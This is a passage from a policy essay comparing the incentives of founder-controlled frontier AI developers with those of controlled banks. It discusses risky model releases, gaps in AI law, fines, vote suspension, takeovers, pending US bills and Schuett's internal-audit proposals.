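0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101 billion dollars.

In the earlier bank example, equity of 21 was enough to remove the temptation to gamble. Here shareholders would need to have $9,900 billion at risk, almost ten times what the company is worth, before the early release stopped being profitable on average. No realistic capital requirement could achieve that. Giving the founder a larger stake would not help either, because the founder's average gain rises with the stake, from $8.9 billion with a tenth of the shares to $44.5 billion with half.

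A supervisor of AI developers would also have trouble seeing the danger in time. Borrowers eventually stop paying bad loans, and even Yes Bank's hidden losses appeared in its accounts after a new chief executive arrived. But an AI model that could help someone build a weapon earns money like any other until someone misuses it, so revenue, profits and the share price can all rise while the risk grows. AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's z-score, so nobody can yet run the bank studies' regressions on them. The conclusions here rest on how similar the incentives are at banks and AI developers, and on a handful of companies.

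Founders may also take risks for reasons other than profit. Suppose the founder in the example gives as much weight to harm to strangers as to harm to shareholders, but believes rivals would create 90 percent of the same danger anyway. Waiting would then reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $20 billion on average, but waiting would cost the founder nearly $100 billion, so an honest and unselfish founder would release the model. If several founders reason this way, each adds to the danger that the others treat as inevitable.

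This belief has some influence on real companies. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic claims that it must use AI to speed up its AI research or lose to its rivals, and refuses to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A fit-and-proper test would not screen out a founder with this view.

The same independence lets a founder be more cautious than the investors, for example by delaying a profitable model when shareholders cannot stop the delay. That is the best argument for Anthropic's structure and for Zuckerberg's and Musk's voting power, and it resembles the case for patient banking families. Founders would also suffer personally in a worldwide disaster, which gives them a reason for care that a bank's owner lacks. But a supervisor cannot rely on founders being cautious, because the structure gives the same freedom to a founder who is wrong about the danger.

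### What AI law leaves out

Anyone who wants 10 percent of a European bank needs regulatory approval. No AI law has a similar rule for developers, so Musk could move xAI into SpaceX without any authority judging whether SpaceX was a suitable owner for a frontier AI developer. The nearest exception is OpenAI, where the attorneys general of California and Delaware could attach conditions to the 2025 restructuring, including some on its safety committee's powers. They could do this because OpenAI began as a charity, so they would not have had the same power over Meta.

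Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people they affect. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this duty. Other people harmed by a model cannot, which leaves them in much the same position as depositors at a controlled bank.

When a company is fined, the people who control it bear little of the loss. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that pace, the maximum European fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion. The seven founders would together bear a tenth of that through their shares, and they would keep all of their votes.

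Suspending votes would be a stronger sanction, but its effects would differ between companies. If a supervisor suspended the founders' share at Anthropic, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. At SpaceX, investors with less than a fifth of the votes would choose the entire board, and they might want faster growth than Musk does. A supervisor would probably have to appoint someone to cast the suspended votes and make sure that this person was independent, which proved difficult at the German bank M.M. Warburg.

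A takeover would be harder still. When a bank fails, the authorities can move its deposits and good loans to a new bank over a weekend, and customers barely notice. For an AI developer, the authorities would first need a trigger other than financial failure, because the company could be both dangerous and highly profitable. They would then have to keep its models secure, decide which services to continue and persuade the researchers to stay. The events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that they would have only a few days to do this. A plan would have to exist beforehand, as it does for large banks.

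*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three main AI proposals before Congress, none of which was law in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for certain harms to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The article doesn't mention a power in any of the three to approve owners, suspend their votes or take over a developer.

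That gap may matter less than it seems, because Musk's voting control of SpaceX does not let him override a regulator that refuses to approve a model. Rules about products avoid the long disputes over an owner's character and influence that delayed bank supervisors. The German supervisor restrained N26 with a simple limit on new customers while the founders still had their veto. Product rules depend, however, on measuring how dangerous a model is, and much of the evidence comes from its developer. A founder who controls the safety staff can influence what they look for, so a regulator needs its own evaluators, or protected sources inside the company, before these rules can work well.

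### What developers could borrow from banks

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has made the most detailed proposals for borrowing from banks. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies the banks' model to AI developers, with research and product teams in place of the lenders. One aim is to find risks that nobody is responsible for. For example, a team that trains a model may assume that the security staff will prevent its theft, while the security staff assume that the model is not yet worth stealing.

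*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), also by Schuett, concentrates on the auditors, who would report to the board instead of the chief executive, tell directors whether the company's safety procedures work, and be available to employees with concerns. Schuett expects that audits will slow the company down, that senior managers may capture the auditors, and that auditors may not know enough about AI to recognise a bad procedure.

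Banks offer evidence for the second of these. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that the three lines of defence had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" at banks, where risk and audit staff often lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. The American requirement that banks have risk committees had no clear effect on ordinary risk, even though few of those banks had a controlling owner. An internal auditor at Meta would report to directors who need Zuckerberg's votes to be elected.

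Schuett's proposals are still worth adopting to prevent accidents that the founder also wants to avoid. They would cost little compared with what these companies spend on computing, and a small chance of preventing another attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably justify the expense. They would also create records, such as an auditor's written warning, that could later reach a regulator, a court or Anthropic's trustees.

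The banking record supports controls enforced from outside the company for decisions that founders make themselves. Some of these controls would need little legislation. A regulator could require prompt notice when a developer removes its safety executive, and require outside evaluators to send their full reports to the government before the company redacts anything. Lawmakers could also require approval for any change in control of a frontier developer, so that anyone who inherits or buys a founder's votes would be vetted, even if the founder never was.

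The main objection to going further and letting a regulator suspend a founder's votes is that governments have their own interests. They buy AI for their armies and want their national companies to win. A government with this power could use it to punish a cautious founder as easily as a reckless one. For AI, the separation that the Basel Committee wants at state-linked banks would mean keeping this power away from the departments that buy the models, with a court able to review each use quickly. Quick review matters because no frontier AI developer could wait ten years, the length of Fininvest's case, to learn who is in charge.
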